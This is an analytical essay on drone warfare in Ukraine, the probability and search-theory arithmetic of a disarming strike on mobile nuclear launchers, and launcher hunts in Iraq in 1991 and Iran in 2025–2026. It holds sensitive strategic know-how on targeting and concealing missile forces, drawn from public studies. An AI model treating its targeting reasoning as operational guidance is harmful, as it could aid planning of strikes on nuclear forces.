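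### A break with the past, or more of the same

Paul Scharre (2026), who writes on military technology, thinks drones and AI have begun a new era of warfare. Constant surveillance makes it hard for either side to mass its forces, drones have replaced artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties, and a cheap weapon can destroy one that costs a thousand times as much. He expects swarms of drones to go further and hunt moving targets on their own. Maurin similarly describes a battlefield where soldiers die faster from being seen than from being outgunned.

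Biddle sees the same contest between lethality and exposure as in earlier wars, but his view and Scharre's are closer than they sound. Scharre agrees that methods matter more than having the most advanced equipment, and cites Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in technology. The two also emphasise different outcomes. Loss rates may have changed little while the ability to take ground has fallen sharply, because soldiers who must hide in pairs can survive but can't take ground as a tank division did in 1940.

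The thin Ukrainian line is a problem for Biddle's argument. He expects skilled attackers to break through defenders who lack depth and reserves, yet Russia has faced 15 soldiers per kilometre, with gaps between their positions, and has not broken through. He could reply that 25 kilometres of drone coverage is a form of depth, or that the attackers lack skill, since Kofman says many Russian assault troops get about two weeks of training. Both replies are plausible, but if drone coverage counts as depth, the theory could explain almost any stalemate.

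Better evidence could come from loss records for well-trained and poorly trained units that fought under similar drone coverage, with training measured before the battle. If Biddle is right, the gap in losses should be wide and perhaps growing. If drones can find and hit almost anyone, the gap should shrink. Another test would be an attack by a well-trained force with tanks, artillery and jammers on a line defended mainly by drones.

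Ukraine's attacks in 2026 come closest to that second test. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, reports that in March Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in one southern sector. The institute considers this impossible under 2025 conditions and attributes it to better planning, strikes on air defences and supply roads, and temporary local control of the air by drones. But Ukraine had also received a new American-made drone with a range of 150 kilometres, and Russian troops had just lost access to the Starlink satellite network, so skill alone can't explain these gains. In May the institute still judged that neither side could manoeuvre on a large scale.

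The evidence so far supports Biddle on survival, because hidden, dispersed troops live much longer than exposed ones, even with drones overhead. But it supports his critics on movement, because staying hidden has become so much harder that even good troops advance only a few kilometres at a time.

### How far adaptation made up for numbers

In *Ukraine's Policy*, an interview with Albats (2026), Kofman explains that Ukraine first used drones to make up for a shortage of shells and soldiers. For a time they did so very well. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, estimates that Russia took between 4,300 and 4,800 square kilometres in the fourth year of the war, about 0.7 per cent of Ukraine. Based on the casualty figure for 2025, roughly 90 Russians were killed or wounded for each square kilometre taken.

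Drones could not fully replace infantry. Watling thinks Ukraine relied on them to cover a shortage of recruits, and that the resulting gaps in the line made Russian infiltration possible. Drone pilots can see far more targets than they can hit, and senior officers told him that they use FPV drones inefficiently because they lack other weapons.

Russia also copied what worked. Ukraine began 2025 with a clear advantage in drones, but Kofman judges that the two sides were about equal by the end of the year. Rochan Consulting's *Impressions from the field research trip to Ukraine* (2025) attributes much of this change to Rubikon, an elite Russian drone organisation. Rubikon hunted Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles, and helped Russia take Pokrovsk after a 22-month campaign. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) says Russian forces advanced up to 15 kilometres there before stalling.

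The balance then shifted again, this time toward Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukraine had been killing Rubikon's pilots since August 2025, and that the unit's quality fell as it expanded. Russian forces gained an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.8 in the same months of 2025, excluding areas they had only infiltrated. Ukrainian and Western officials say that Russian losses have exceeded recruitment since December 2025, which would mean that Russia's advantage in numbers is shrinking. Meduza, whose casualty count stops at that month, could neither confirm nor refute the officials' claim.

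The institute estimates that Russia lost more ground than it gained in October, according to *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026). Reports for November conflict. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites the institute for a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres, while *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Kostenko, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, reports a net Russian loss. Such disagreements are common now that the two sides' positions are mixed together. For March, one group of mapmakers estimated that Russia gained 160 square kilometres, and another estimated 25.

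Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, thinks Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run out of strength. Kofman, in Arch Frontline's *The main danger not the Russian advance but the air terror*, sees no prospect of a Russian breakthrough in the foreseeable future but thinks it is too early to say that Ukraine is winning. Ukraine's better methods have kept a larger army from winning for nearly five years but have not enabled Ukraine to drive that army out, and Russia took only about a year to catch up with Ukraine in drones.

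## What a disarming strike requires, and how much better decisions can add

An army can win a battle while most of its enemies are still alive, because many of them retreat or surrender once it breaks through. If an attack fails, the commander can often try again the next day. Early kills are the most valuable in a battle, because a tank destroyed in the first minute can't fire for the rest of the fight. In a disarming strike, the last kills matter most, because an enemy who has lost all but a few launchers has little reason to hold back from firing them.

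### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose a state has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of 100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that at most two survive |
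|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Even with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target, the attacker has almost no chance of destroying them all. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the attacker's failure rate per target could be only about one in 10,000.

Missile defence could make up part of the difference. If the attacker can shoot down 80 per cent of the missiles that surviving launchers fire, only 1 launcher in 100 gets a warhead through instead of 5. The attacker then escapes unharmed 37 per cent of the time.

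Failures may also share a cause, such as a wrong assumption about where the launchers hide. Suppose a plan has a 5 per cent chance of failing completely, and otherwise destroys each launcher with 99.9 per cent probability. The average is still about five survivors, but the attacker has an 86 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. A leader who knew only the average could not tell this plan from the first one in the table.

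How many surviving warheads an attacker could accept is a matter of opinion. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) asked whether the United States could still limit the damage from Chinese retaliation. They put the lower end of their threshold at ten medium-yield warheads on ten cities. They quote McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". Their threshold applies to a leader who already expects to be attacked, and the prospect of far less damage would deter a leader from starting a war. In *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (2017), an exchange of letters about their article, Matthew Kroenig objects to any threshold, arguing that a president would always want to save as many people as possible.

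### Five steps for each launcher

The chance of destroying one launcher is itself a product:

success = found × tracked × reached in time × destroyed × confirmed

The attacker has to find the launcher, track it until firing a weapon at it, get the weapon there before the launcher moves or fires, hit hard enough to destroy it, and check the result. Each factor is the chance that one step succeeds if the earlier ones have. The check matters because an attacker who can't tell a destroyed launcher from a working one must either use more weapons on it or accept the risk that it can still fire.

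If each of the five steps works 95 per cent of the time, the sequence works only 77 per cent of the time. For the sequence to work 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to work 99.8 per cent of the time.

One weak step limits how much improving the others can help. If the attacker finds only half of the 100 launchers, the other 50 survive even if every later step is perfect. With the four later steps at 95 per cent each, the attacker would destroy about 41 launchers. Perfecting all four would raise this to 50, but so would leaving them at 95 per cent and finding 61 per cent of the launchers instead of 50 per cent.

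Skill in the later steps therefore adds more when the attacker has better sensors. Perfecting those steps lets the attacker destroy 9 more launchers if it can find half of the total, and 19 more if it can find them all.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that today's nuclear forces survive largely because the first two steps are difficult. Better decisions would help an attacker most if they let it find a larger share of launchers with its existing sensors.

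### Deciding where to look

Search theory is the mathematics of using limited search effort well. It began in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which had to find hostile submarines in the Second World War (*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, 2023). The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed it for a stationary target, and others later refined it (Hong, *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, 2022).

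Suppose a launcher is in one of ten areas. Let e be the search effort spent on an area, measured for example in hours of satellite or aircraft time. A standard assumption is that effort e in the right area finds the launcher with probability 1 − exp(−e). One unit of effort then finds it 63 per cent of the time, two units 86 per cent and three units 95 per cent. Each extra unit adds less because more of it is spent on ground the searcher has already checked.

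An attacker with three units who knows nothing about the launcher's habits can do no better than spread the units evenly across the areas. Each area then gets 0.3 units, and the chance of detection is 26 per cent.

Now suppose the attacker learns that the crew spends half its time in one favourite area and divides the rest equally among the other nine. In the best allocation, a little extra effort adds the same amount in every area, since otherwise the attacker could gain by moving effort between areas. The probability that the crew is in an area, multiplied by exp(−e), must therefore be the same for all ten. The favourite area is nine times as likely as any other, so it gets ln 9, or about 2.2, more units than each of the rest. The favourite gets 2.28 units and the others get 0.08 each.

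The chance of detection rises to 49 per cent. An attacker who spread the search evenly would need 6.7 units, or 2.2 times the effort, to do as well. In this example, good decisions help more than doubling the number of sensors would.

Almost all of the gain comes from knowing which area the crews favour. An attacker who put all three units into that area would find the launcher nearly 48 per cent of the time, so the exact calculation adds only about one percentage point. The calculation is not difficult either. *The Theory of Search* treats it as a problem in convex programming, where a plan that no small change can improve is also the best plan overall. A planner far cleverer than any human staff would therefore gain little by doing this calculation better, and would instead have to be better at working out where crews like to go.

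The value of knowing the habit also depends on how much searching the attacker can already do. Once the attacker has more than about 2.2 units, knowing the habit is always worth 3.7 extra units, which helps an attacker with three units a great deal and one with thirty only a little. A disarming strike needs at least a 99 per cent chance of finding the launcher. To reach 99 per cent, an attacker who doesn't know the habit needs 46 units and one who does needs 42, a saving of only 8 per cent.

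Better judgment about where to point sensors gains an attacker nothing if it has no sensors. The benefit grows as the attacker adds sensors, peaks at about 25 percentage points with 1.8 units, and falls to less than two points with thirty. In economic terms, sensors and judgment are complements up to the peak and substitutes after it.

### A launcher that hides at random

The launcher's owner can remove the whole advantage by having the crew choose among the ten areas at random, with equal chances. The attacker's best allocation is then an even spread, and the best result is 26 per cent again. The crew needs only a ten-sided die to choose, and greater planning skill doesn't help the attacker predict the roll.

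An attacker who still expects the crew to follow its old habit does even worse. With 2.28 units in the former favourite area, the chance of finding a launcher that hides at random falls to 16 per cent. If the crew has learned of the attacker's plan and avoids that area, the chance falls to 8 per cent. *Search Games with Predictions* (2024) examines this trade-off between the gain from trusting a prediction that may be wrong and the loss from being misled by it.

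*Distribution of continuous search effort for the detection of a target* (Dambreville and Le Cadre, 2001) explains that Koopman's approach rules out a target that reacts, because it assumes fixed odds of where the target is. The alternative is to treat the search as a game between searcher and target and look for a saddle point, as Biddle did in his model of land battles.

When hiding places differ in quality, a launcher crew choosing among them at random does best to favour the better ones. Suppose that a single look finds a launcher in open country 80 per cent of the time and one in forest 20 per cent of the time. If the crew divides its time equally, a searcher who looks in the open first has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the crew spends four fifths of its time in the forest, the first look has a 16 per cent chance of success wherever the searcher looks. Always hiding in the forest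 would raise that chance to 20 per cent. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) calls the uneven split an equalizing strategy, because it makes all the places equally attractive to the searcher at the start. It is the best strategy in some games of this kind but not all.

The contest favours the hider. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) notes that the best search against a fixed pattern of hiding is simple to calculate. But in the games covered by *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025), the hider always has a best random strategy, which guarantees a minimum average search time however good the searcher is. The hider could also use AI to find good probabilities for hiding in each of hundreds of real places, and to check that crews haven't slipped into habits.

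Hiding at random is harder for a real army than for a player in a game. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) models one limit, that each location can hold only so many items. A state with 100 launchers and tunnels for 20 has to put the other 80 elsewhere. The political scientists Green and Long, who think the United States could do better against Chinese launchers than Glaser and Fetter expect, add several more limits. Crews have to refuel, rest and coordinate with their support vehicles, usually by radio. Heavy vehicles need good roads, and steep valleys may have only one. An authoritarian government may also keep its warheads under close control because it fears its own officers.

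Real crews will therefore fall between the two extremes. If a launcher spends 30 per cent of its time in the favourite area instead of half, the best allocation of three units finds it 34 per cent of the time, a gain equivalent to having about 1.4 times the effort. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how predictable real crews are, so these figures show how the gain depends on habit, but not how large it would be against China or Russia.

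### Assigning weapons to targets

An attacker with a list of targets has to decide which weapon to send to each. Suppose the targets are one silo and one mobile launcher, and the attacker has two weapons. The more accurate weapon destroys either target 90 per cent of the time. The other destroys the launcher 90 per cent of the time but the silo only 20 per cent of the time. The attacker has an 81 per cent chance of destroying both targets if the more accurate weapon goes to the silo and the other to the launcher, compared with 18 per cent if they are swapped.

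Choosing the best target for each weapon is easy with two weapons, but there are 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to aim 200 weapons at 100 targets. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites a 1986 proof that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer in large cases. Planners use approximate methods instead. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) describes many of them, including some that assign sensors and weapons together and some for attacks in several stages.

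Better methods help most when weapons and targets vary a lot, because when they are all alike, sensible planning soon leaves little room for improvement. If 200 identical weapons each have a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher, and each picks one of 100 launchers at random, about 16 launchers survive because some get five weapons and others none. Aiming two at each launcher reduces the average to one survivor. No planner can do better with the same 200 weapons fired all at once. To have a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker needs a third weapon for each, or 300 in total.

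An attacker who could check the results before firing again would need about 111 weapons instead of 300 for the same result. The first 100 would leave about 10 launchers, the next 10 would leave one, and one more weapon would probably destroy that one.

Commanders in land battles do this all the time, but three rounds of missiles, each with a flight time of thirty minutes, would take an hour and a half. By then the surviving launchers would have moved or fired. A disarming strike therefore leaves too little time to get most of the saving that good decisions can provide.

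### Decoys and movement

Decoys use up weapons. If the owner of the 100 launchers adds 400 decoys that the attacker can't tell from real launchers, 300 weapons can cover only three fifths of the targets, and about 46 real launchers survive. Putting three weapons on every target would take 1,500.

Suppose the attacker then learns to identify both launchers and decoys correctly 90 per cent of the time. The target list shrinks to 130 (90 launchers and 40 decoys), and the 300 weapons destroy nearly all of them. But the 10 launchers mistaken for decoys survive, however well the planner assigns the weapons. This gain also comes from extracting more information from the sensors, not from better decisions about how to use it.

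Suppose the attacker can search one of the ten areas each day and never misses a launcher there. A launcher that stays put is found after 5.5 days on average and ten at most. One that moves to a random area every night is found after ten days on average, and has a 35 per cent chance of still being hidden after ten days, because the attacker can't rule out areas it has already searched. An attack on 100 launchers needs accurate positions for all of them at once, so finding each one at some point during a month is not enough.

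Even when the attacker knows a launcher's position, destroying it takes more weapons if it can also move. The area it could reach before a warhead arrives grows with the square of both its speed and the delay, so doubling its speed quadruples the area the attacker must hit.

### What published models assume

Academic estimates of how many launchers would survive differ mostly because of their assumptions about movement and concealment. The clearest example is the contrast between Li (2007), *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, and Glaser and Fetter's reply to their critics. Both work out what happens if the United States knows where a Chinese launcher is when it fires.

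| Assumption or result | Li | Glaser and Fetter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Ordinary roads | Open desert |
| Speed of launcher | 20 to 40 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Time until warheads arrive | 14 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Area the launcher could reach | About 70 to 270 sq km | 3,300 sq km |
| Warheads needed for each launcher | 2 to 16 | About 75 to 190 |

Li assumed that China would have about 20 such launchers and no effective early warning system. Destroying them at 16 warheads each would take 320 warheads, and the United States then had 1,632 of the relevant type on its submarines. Li concluded that mobility alone would not save the launchers, and that they had to avoid being tracked.

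Glaser and Fetter considered a fast, blast-resistant launcher that China could build for the Gobi Desert. They gave the attacker every other advantage, including perfect information at launch and instant retargeting, and estimated that the whole American ballistic missile force, with 1,490 warheads, would destroy only 8 to 20 of these launchers. In their original article, they assumed that existing launchers had to stay on paved roads, and estimated that the United States could destroy 25 moving ones with 100 to 300 nuclear weapons if it could reliably detect them.

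These studies examine space radar most closely because it works at night and through cloud. Li assumed a network of 21 American satellites and calculated how often they could detect a launcher. On a road beside three-storey buildings, the radar had a clear view from less than a quarter of the angles it could use. Hills blocked a similar share of angles, and trees on both sides of the road blocked nearly all of them. The radar mode designed to pick out moving vehicles also could not detect a launcher that had stopped. Li therefore suggested that China occasionally move a few unarmed missiles, in cloudy weather and on sheltered routes, and send the warheads separately when needed.

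All of this is skill in Biddle's sense, since it makes the same launcher less exposed to the same radar. Green and Long object that mountains hide less than Glaser and Fetter suppose, because satellites view them from above. Li's calculation already allows for that, and a 45-degree hillside still blocks most of the useful angles.

MacDonald simulated several radar networks against model arsenals in *Hide and Seek* (2021) and found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap countermeasures could still defeat the network. Small satellites may bring the cost down, and Glaser and Fetter grant that near-continuous radar coverage is becoming far more affordable. But they expect China could afford hundreds of jammers for each missile and could cover real launchers with materials that make them look like decoys.

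Green and Long accuse Glaser and Fetter of the "fallacy of the last move", which means stopping the analysis once one side has found a countermeasure, as if the other could not respond. For example, radar could direct a second sensor towards a suspected decoy, and jamming might reveal which area China was protecting. Glaser and Fetter accept the general point but answer that China is rich and advanced enough to keep responding too. Neither pair has modelled the full contest, so their disagreement rests on judgments about which country would stay ahead.

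Glaser and Fetter assumed that the United States had found all of China's roughly 20 operational silos, and estimated a 55 to 95 per cent chance that an attack would destroy every missile in them. If the outcomes are independent, this implies a chance of about 97 to 99.7 per cent of destroying the missile in any one silo. With the same odds for each of 100 silos, the chance of destroying all the missiles would be between 5 and 77 per cent.

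They also found that the attacker would do better by detecting its own missile failures during the attack and quickly sending replacements. This raised the chance of complete success to at least 90 per cent. This tactic is the best example in these studies of decisions making up for weapons that don't work, but it requires spare missiles, reliable information about the failures and a way to reprogram the spares in minutes.

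Lieber and Press have long been more confident about the attacker's chances. According to Li, they argued in 2006 that the United States could already destroy China's long-range nuclear force, which then consisted mainly of missiles in silos. Their later argument about better sensors and accuracy, which they also make in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), concerns the steps of finding and destroying the weapons.

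Glaser and Fetter think the outcome of a strike on China's mobile missiles depends largely on how China operates them. According to the public reports they used, China kept its launchers in garrison in peacetime and stored the warheads elsewhere. Crews trained at prepared launch sites with a distinctive turning loop, and private analysts had found many of these sites in commercial satellite photographs. An attacker could exploit such habits by striking before the launchers left garrison, or by deceiving China's leaders into thinking they had more time.

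An attacker's most valuable decision may therefore be when to strike. Suppose that 80 of 100 launchers are in known garrisons and 20 are in the field. If the attacker destroys 99 per cent of the first group and half of the second, about 11 survive. If all 100 have dispersed and the attacker can still destroy only half, 50 survive. But even a complete surprise attack would have to deal with the launchers already in the field, and Glaser and Fetter note that Russia routinely keeps some there. China could do the same at any time, though this would increase the risks of accident and theft.

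*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured in all three cases, and Wu infers that China's leaders think even a very low chance of it is enough to deter an attack. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls this approach "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China tries to keep an opponent from being confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely. To overcome this kind of deterrence, an attacker would need a plan that works and good reason to believe, before trying it, that its target list includes every launcher.

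## Attempts to destroy dispersed missile launchers and bombers, 1991 to 2026

Nobody has attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear power. The closest evidence comes from attacks on other hidden or dispersed forces: Iraq's missile launchers in 1991, Iran's in 2025 and 2026, and Russia's bombers in 2025. The results ranged from no confirmed kills to perhaps half of the enemy's launchers. The attackers' equipment, their planning and the defenders' methods all differed between campaigns, so no campaign isolates the effect of good decisions. But the campaigns do show which steps, from finding a launcher to confirming its destruction, gave attackers the most trouble.

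### The Scud hunt of 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, mainly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition soon controlled the air, and American satellites detected each launch from the rocket's heat. Coalition aircraft carried infrared sensors and radar but could not watch the whole launch area all the time.

The pseudonymous blogger Secretary of Defense Rock estimates in *Square Peg in a Round Hole* that there were roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile forces, plus 1,000 patrols that searched for launchers but attacked something else. Only about 215 of the strikes were against mobile launchers. The rest hit fixed sites, factories, and culverts and bridges where launchers might have been hidden.

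Aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers, but analysts later estimated that Iraq had only about 36. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, most, and perhaps all, of the targets were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like a Scud on a sensor. After the war, American analysts could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

The coalition had no plan for hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. American intelligence had described in December 1990 how Iraq was dispersing its launchers, moving them at night and hiding them in buildings and covered trenches, but senior commanders thought the Scud had little military importance. The opening strikes targeted 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq, which Iraq never used.

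Poor sensors limited how much better planning could have helped. In a pre-war test, even when crews had a launcher's exact coordinates, the types of aircraft that later hunted Scuds had less than an even chance of finding it on any one attempt, and almost no chance if the missile wasn't upright.

The Iraqis also hid their launchers well. They had dispersed much of the force by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the war. They shortened the time needed to prepare a launch, mostly avoided radio and radar signals beforehand, put decoys in the launch areas, and often fired at night or under low cloud. Coalition pilots saw 42 launches but kept the launch site in view long enough to attack it in only eight cases.

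The hunt for launchers reduced Iraqi missile fire. Iraq launched 49 missiles in the first ten days and 39 in the remaining thirty, so the rate fell from 4.9 a day to 1.3. Secretary of Defense Rock attributes this to the danger patrols posed to the crews and to attacks on the routes between missile stores and launch areas. The rate rose again in the last two weeks, and on 25 February a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

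The same pattern had appeared in 1944. Allied bombers damaged the large German launch sites in northern France so badly that Germany used at most two of the 96 identified. It then built small, camouflaged sites and fired an average of 80 missiles a day at the height of that summer, despite thousands of Allied sorties.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites Long and Green's 2014 argument that the Scud hunt is a poor guide to attacks on nuclear forces because the stakes and the available intelligence were so different. Commanders who regarded the Scud as a nuisance had little reason to prepare. A state that planned to disarm a nuclear opponent would probably study the opponent's launchers for years first, as Israel did with Iran's.

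### Israel's campaign of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's missile and nuclear programmes, beginning a twelve-day war. Israeli agents had penetrated Iran's armed forces and smuggled attack drones into the country. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* describes an opening attack in which about 200 fighter aircraft used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets. The attack killed the heads of Iran's armed forces and of the Revolutionary Guard, which operates Iran's missiles, and the commanders of the Guard's missile, drone and air defence units.

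Israel quickly gained control of the air over western Iran. Fighters attacked launchers and missile stores nearly every day. Armed drones stayed overhead around the clock, and some destroyed launchers that were about to fire. Israel lost no crewed aircraft.

Iran kept much of its force in "missile cities", networks of tunnels under mountains, which protect a launcher until it has to come out. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) explains that Iran had no effective air defences to cover the entrances, so Israeli aircraft could hit launchers as they emerged and then seal the rest inside. Ynet's *Game-changer partnership* adds that Iran had not seriously prepared its launch network for a surprise attack. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025), the Israeli military said its strikes had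 forced Iranian missile units to withdraw from western to central Iran, further from Israel.

Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the pre-war force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs details how Iran's missile launches handed Israel a strategic advantage* reports a higher estimate, by the analysts Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda, that Israel destroyed about half of some 400 launchers. Either figure is far better than the result of 1991. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* (2026) calls the campaign arguably the first in which aircraft destroyed mobile launchers in large numbers. But Iran still fired about 500 missiles during the war, and was still launching 40 or 50 at a time several days into it.

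Much of Israel's success in the first hours came from good planning, as its surprise attack killed the people who would have organised the retaliation. After that, success depended more on drones that could watch one valley for hours, which the coalition of 1991 didn't have. Israel's opponent had also gathered many launchers in bases that Israel knew about. Because Israel had all three advantages at once, we can't tell from the improvement since 1991 how much each contributed.

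Even in this campaign, Israel might have caught more launchers underground by using the same aircraft differently. Binnie noted in *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* that Israel did not attack every known missile base within its range at the outset, and spent some of its effort on targets that posed no immediate threat. But some of those choices reflected other aims, since Israel was also trying to damage Iran's nuclear programme.

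### The hunt for launchers in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 7–8 April. By 6 April the Americans alone had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Lopez (2026) reports in *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* that these included over 450 missile storage facilities and 4,000 targets that appeared only after aircraft were in the air. The Americans also had AI tools to help with planning.

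The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* explains how a launch worked. The crew loaded the missile inside a tunnel and entered its navigation and weather data, which could take as little as an hour. The launcher, a truck up to 20 metres long, then drove to its firing site. The crew could set up and fire in about ten minutes at a site they had prepared, but they might need another 30 minutes on a roadside or in a field, because they had to steady the truck and recalculate their position. Satellites detected the heat from the launch and passed the location to drones, aircraft and missile units, so the crew had to pack up and hide immediately.

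The attackers chose cleverly where to use their drones and bombs. They collapsed some tunnel entrances and apparently left others open, so that launchers would have to come out where drones were waiting. This made the same number of drones more effective. Aircraft also hit the bulldozers that Iran sent to clear the entrances, and the United States laid mines on roads leading out of the bases.

Iran had adapted since the previous summer by spreading some launchers around the countryside and hiding them in barns, in thickets and under bridges. Small units could fire without waiting for orders from above. These methods made attacks smaller and less coordinated, and trucks bringing new missiles to a hidden launcher could reveal its location.

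Iranian fire fell quickly but never stopped. The United Arab Emirates reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days, then 9, 12 and 3 on the following three. *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs, 2026) reports that launches of missiles and drones were down by more than 90 per cent by 25 March. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported steady fire of about 21 ballistic missiles a day at targets in the Gulf in mid-March, and on 26 March Iran fired 15 at the Emirates alone.

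The attackers' progress also slowed. Israel said in early March that it had destroyed more than 300 launchers. On 27 March, *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave the Israeli total as more than 335. If both figures are roughly right, the attackers destroyed most of these launchers in the first week, when they could use what they had learned before the war, and only about 35 more in the next three weeks. Search theory predicts this slowdown, because the launchers that are easiest to find are destroyed first.

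A shortage of weapons limited what good targeting could achieve. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that the United States had few bombs able to destroy deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. At many bases it therefore sealed the entrances instead of destroying the missiles and launchers inside. This was a sensible use of scarce bombs, and it kept many launchers out of the fighting for a time. But by early May Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites, including 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) reports that Iran had also repaired some damaged missiles and finished new ones that were nearly complete when the war began.

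### Conflicting estimates of the survivors

Estimates of the share of its launchers Iran had left ranged from a fifth to three quarters. They include Israeli and American figures and an independent estimate from *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), an article by FDD, a Washington research institute that favours further strikes. The figures for early April come from *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues.

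| Date of report (2026) | Who made the estimate | Launchers left | Missiles left | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Israeli military | About a third | No figure | The Express Tribune |
| 13 March | Two Western assessments | About 40% | No figure | The Express Tribune |
| 27 March | Israeli military official | About 30% of launch capacity | No figure | Stewart and colleagues |
| 27 March | US intelligence | No figure | A third certainly destroyed, another third probably damaged or buried | Stewart and colleagues |
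| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% | No figure | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half | No figure | Britzky and colleagues |
| 7 May | US intelligence | About 75% | About 70% | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 12 May | US intelligence | About 70% | About 70% | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 26 May | FDD | About half | Half to two thirds | FDD |

Much of the gap between the Israeli and American estimates in early April comes from what each side counted. Israel did not count launchers trapped behind collapsed tunnel entrances as operational, while the American total may have included them. If Iran began with 400 launchers, and the attackers wrecked 200 and trapped 100, Israel would report that 25 per cent were operational and the United States that 50 per cent were intact. Both figures would be correct, but the Israeli one would rise to 50 per cent if Iran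 cleared the tunnels.

Clearing tunnels does not easily explain why the American figure then rose to 70 or 75 per cent. If the April estimate already included the trapped launchers, freeing them would not have raised the figure. American analysts may have decided that they had overestimated the damage, or Iran may have repaired some launchers or started with more than anyone had thought. The head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told the Senate in May that the reports of a largely intact missile force were "not accurate", but gave no other figure.

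Nobody outside Iran knew how many launchers it had before the war, so every percentage is doubtful. If 335 launchers were 70 per cent of the total, Iran started with about 480. Yet estimates for the June 2025 war imply that Iran ended it with only 200 to 240, so it would have had to add 240 to 280 in eight months. It may have done so, or the later total may include launchers for short-range missiles that the earlier one left out. Israel may also have overstated its successes in one or both wars, as air forces often have. After NATO bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1999, its own inspectors found far fewer wrecked tanks than it had claimed.

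Missile counts are no more certain. Israel estimated that Iran began the war with 2,500 missiles able to reach Israel. On 5 April an Israeli air force official thought that just over 1,000 of these remained. Ynet's *US intelligence* reports that, days earlier, officials had told Israeli ministers that Iran had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles. The American figure of 70 per cent combined ballistic and cruise missiles, so it isn't directly comparable with either of those estimates.

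In November 2026, seven months after the ceasefire, American intelligence estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Officials had low confidence even in that range. *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites an Israeli estimate of more than 1,500, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* gives an estimate of at least 1,700. None of these estimates covers launchers. If Iran had built 50 missiles a month since the ceasefire, about 350 of those 1,700 would be new and about 1,350 would have survived the war.

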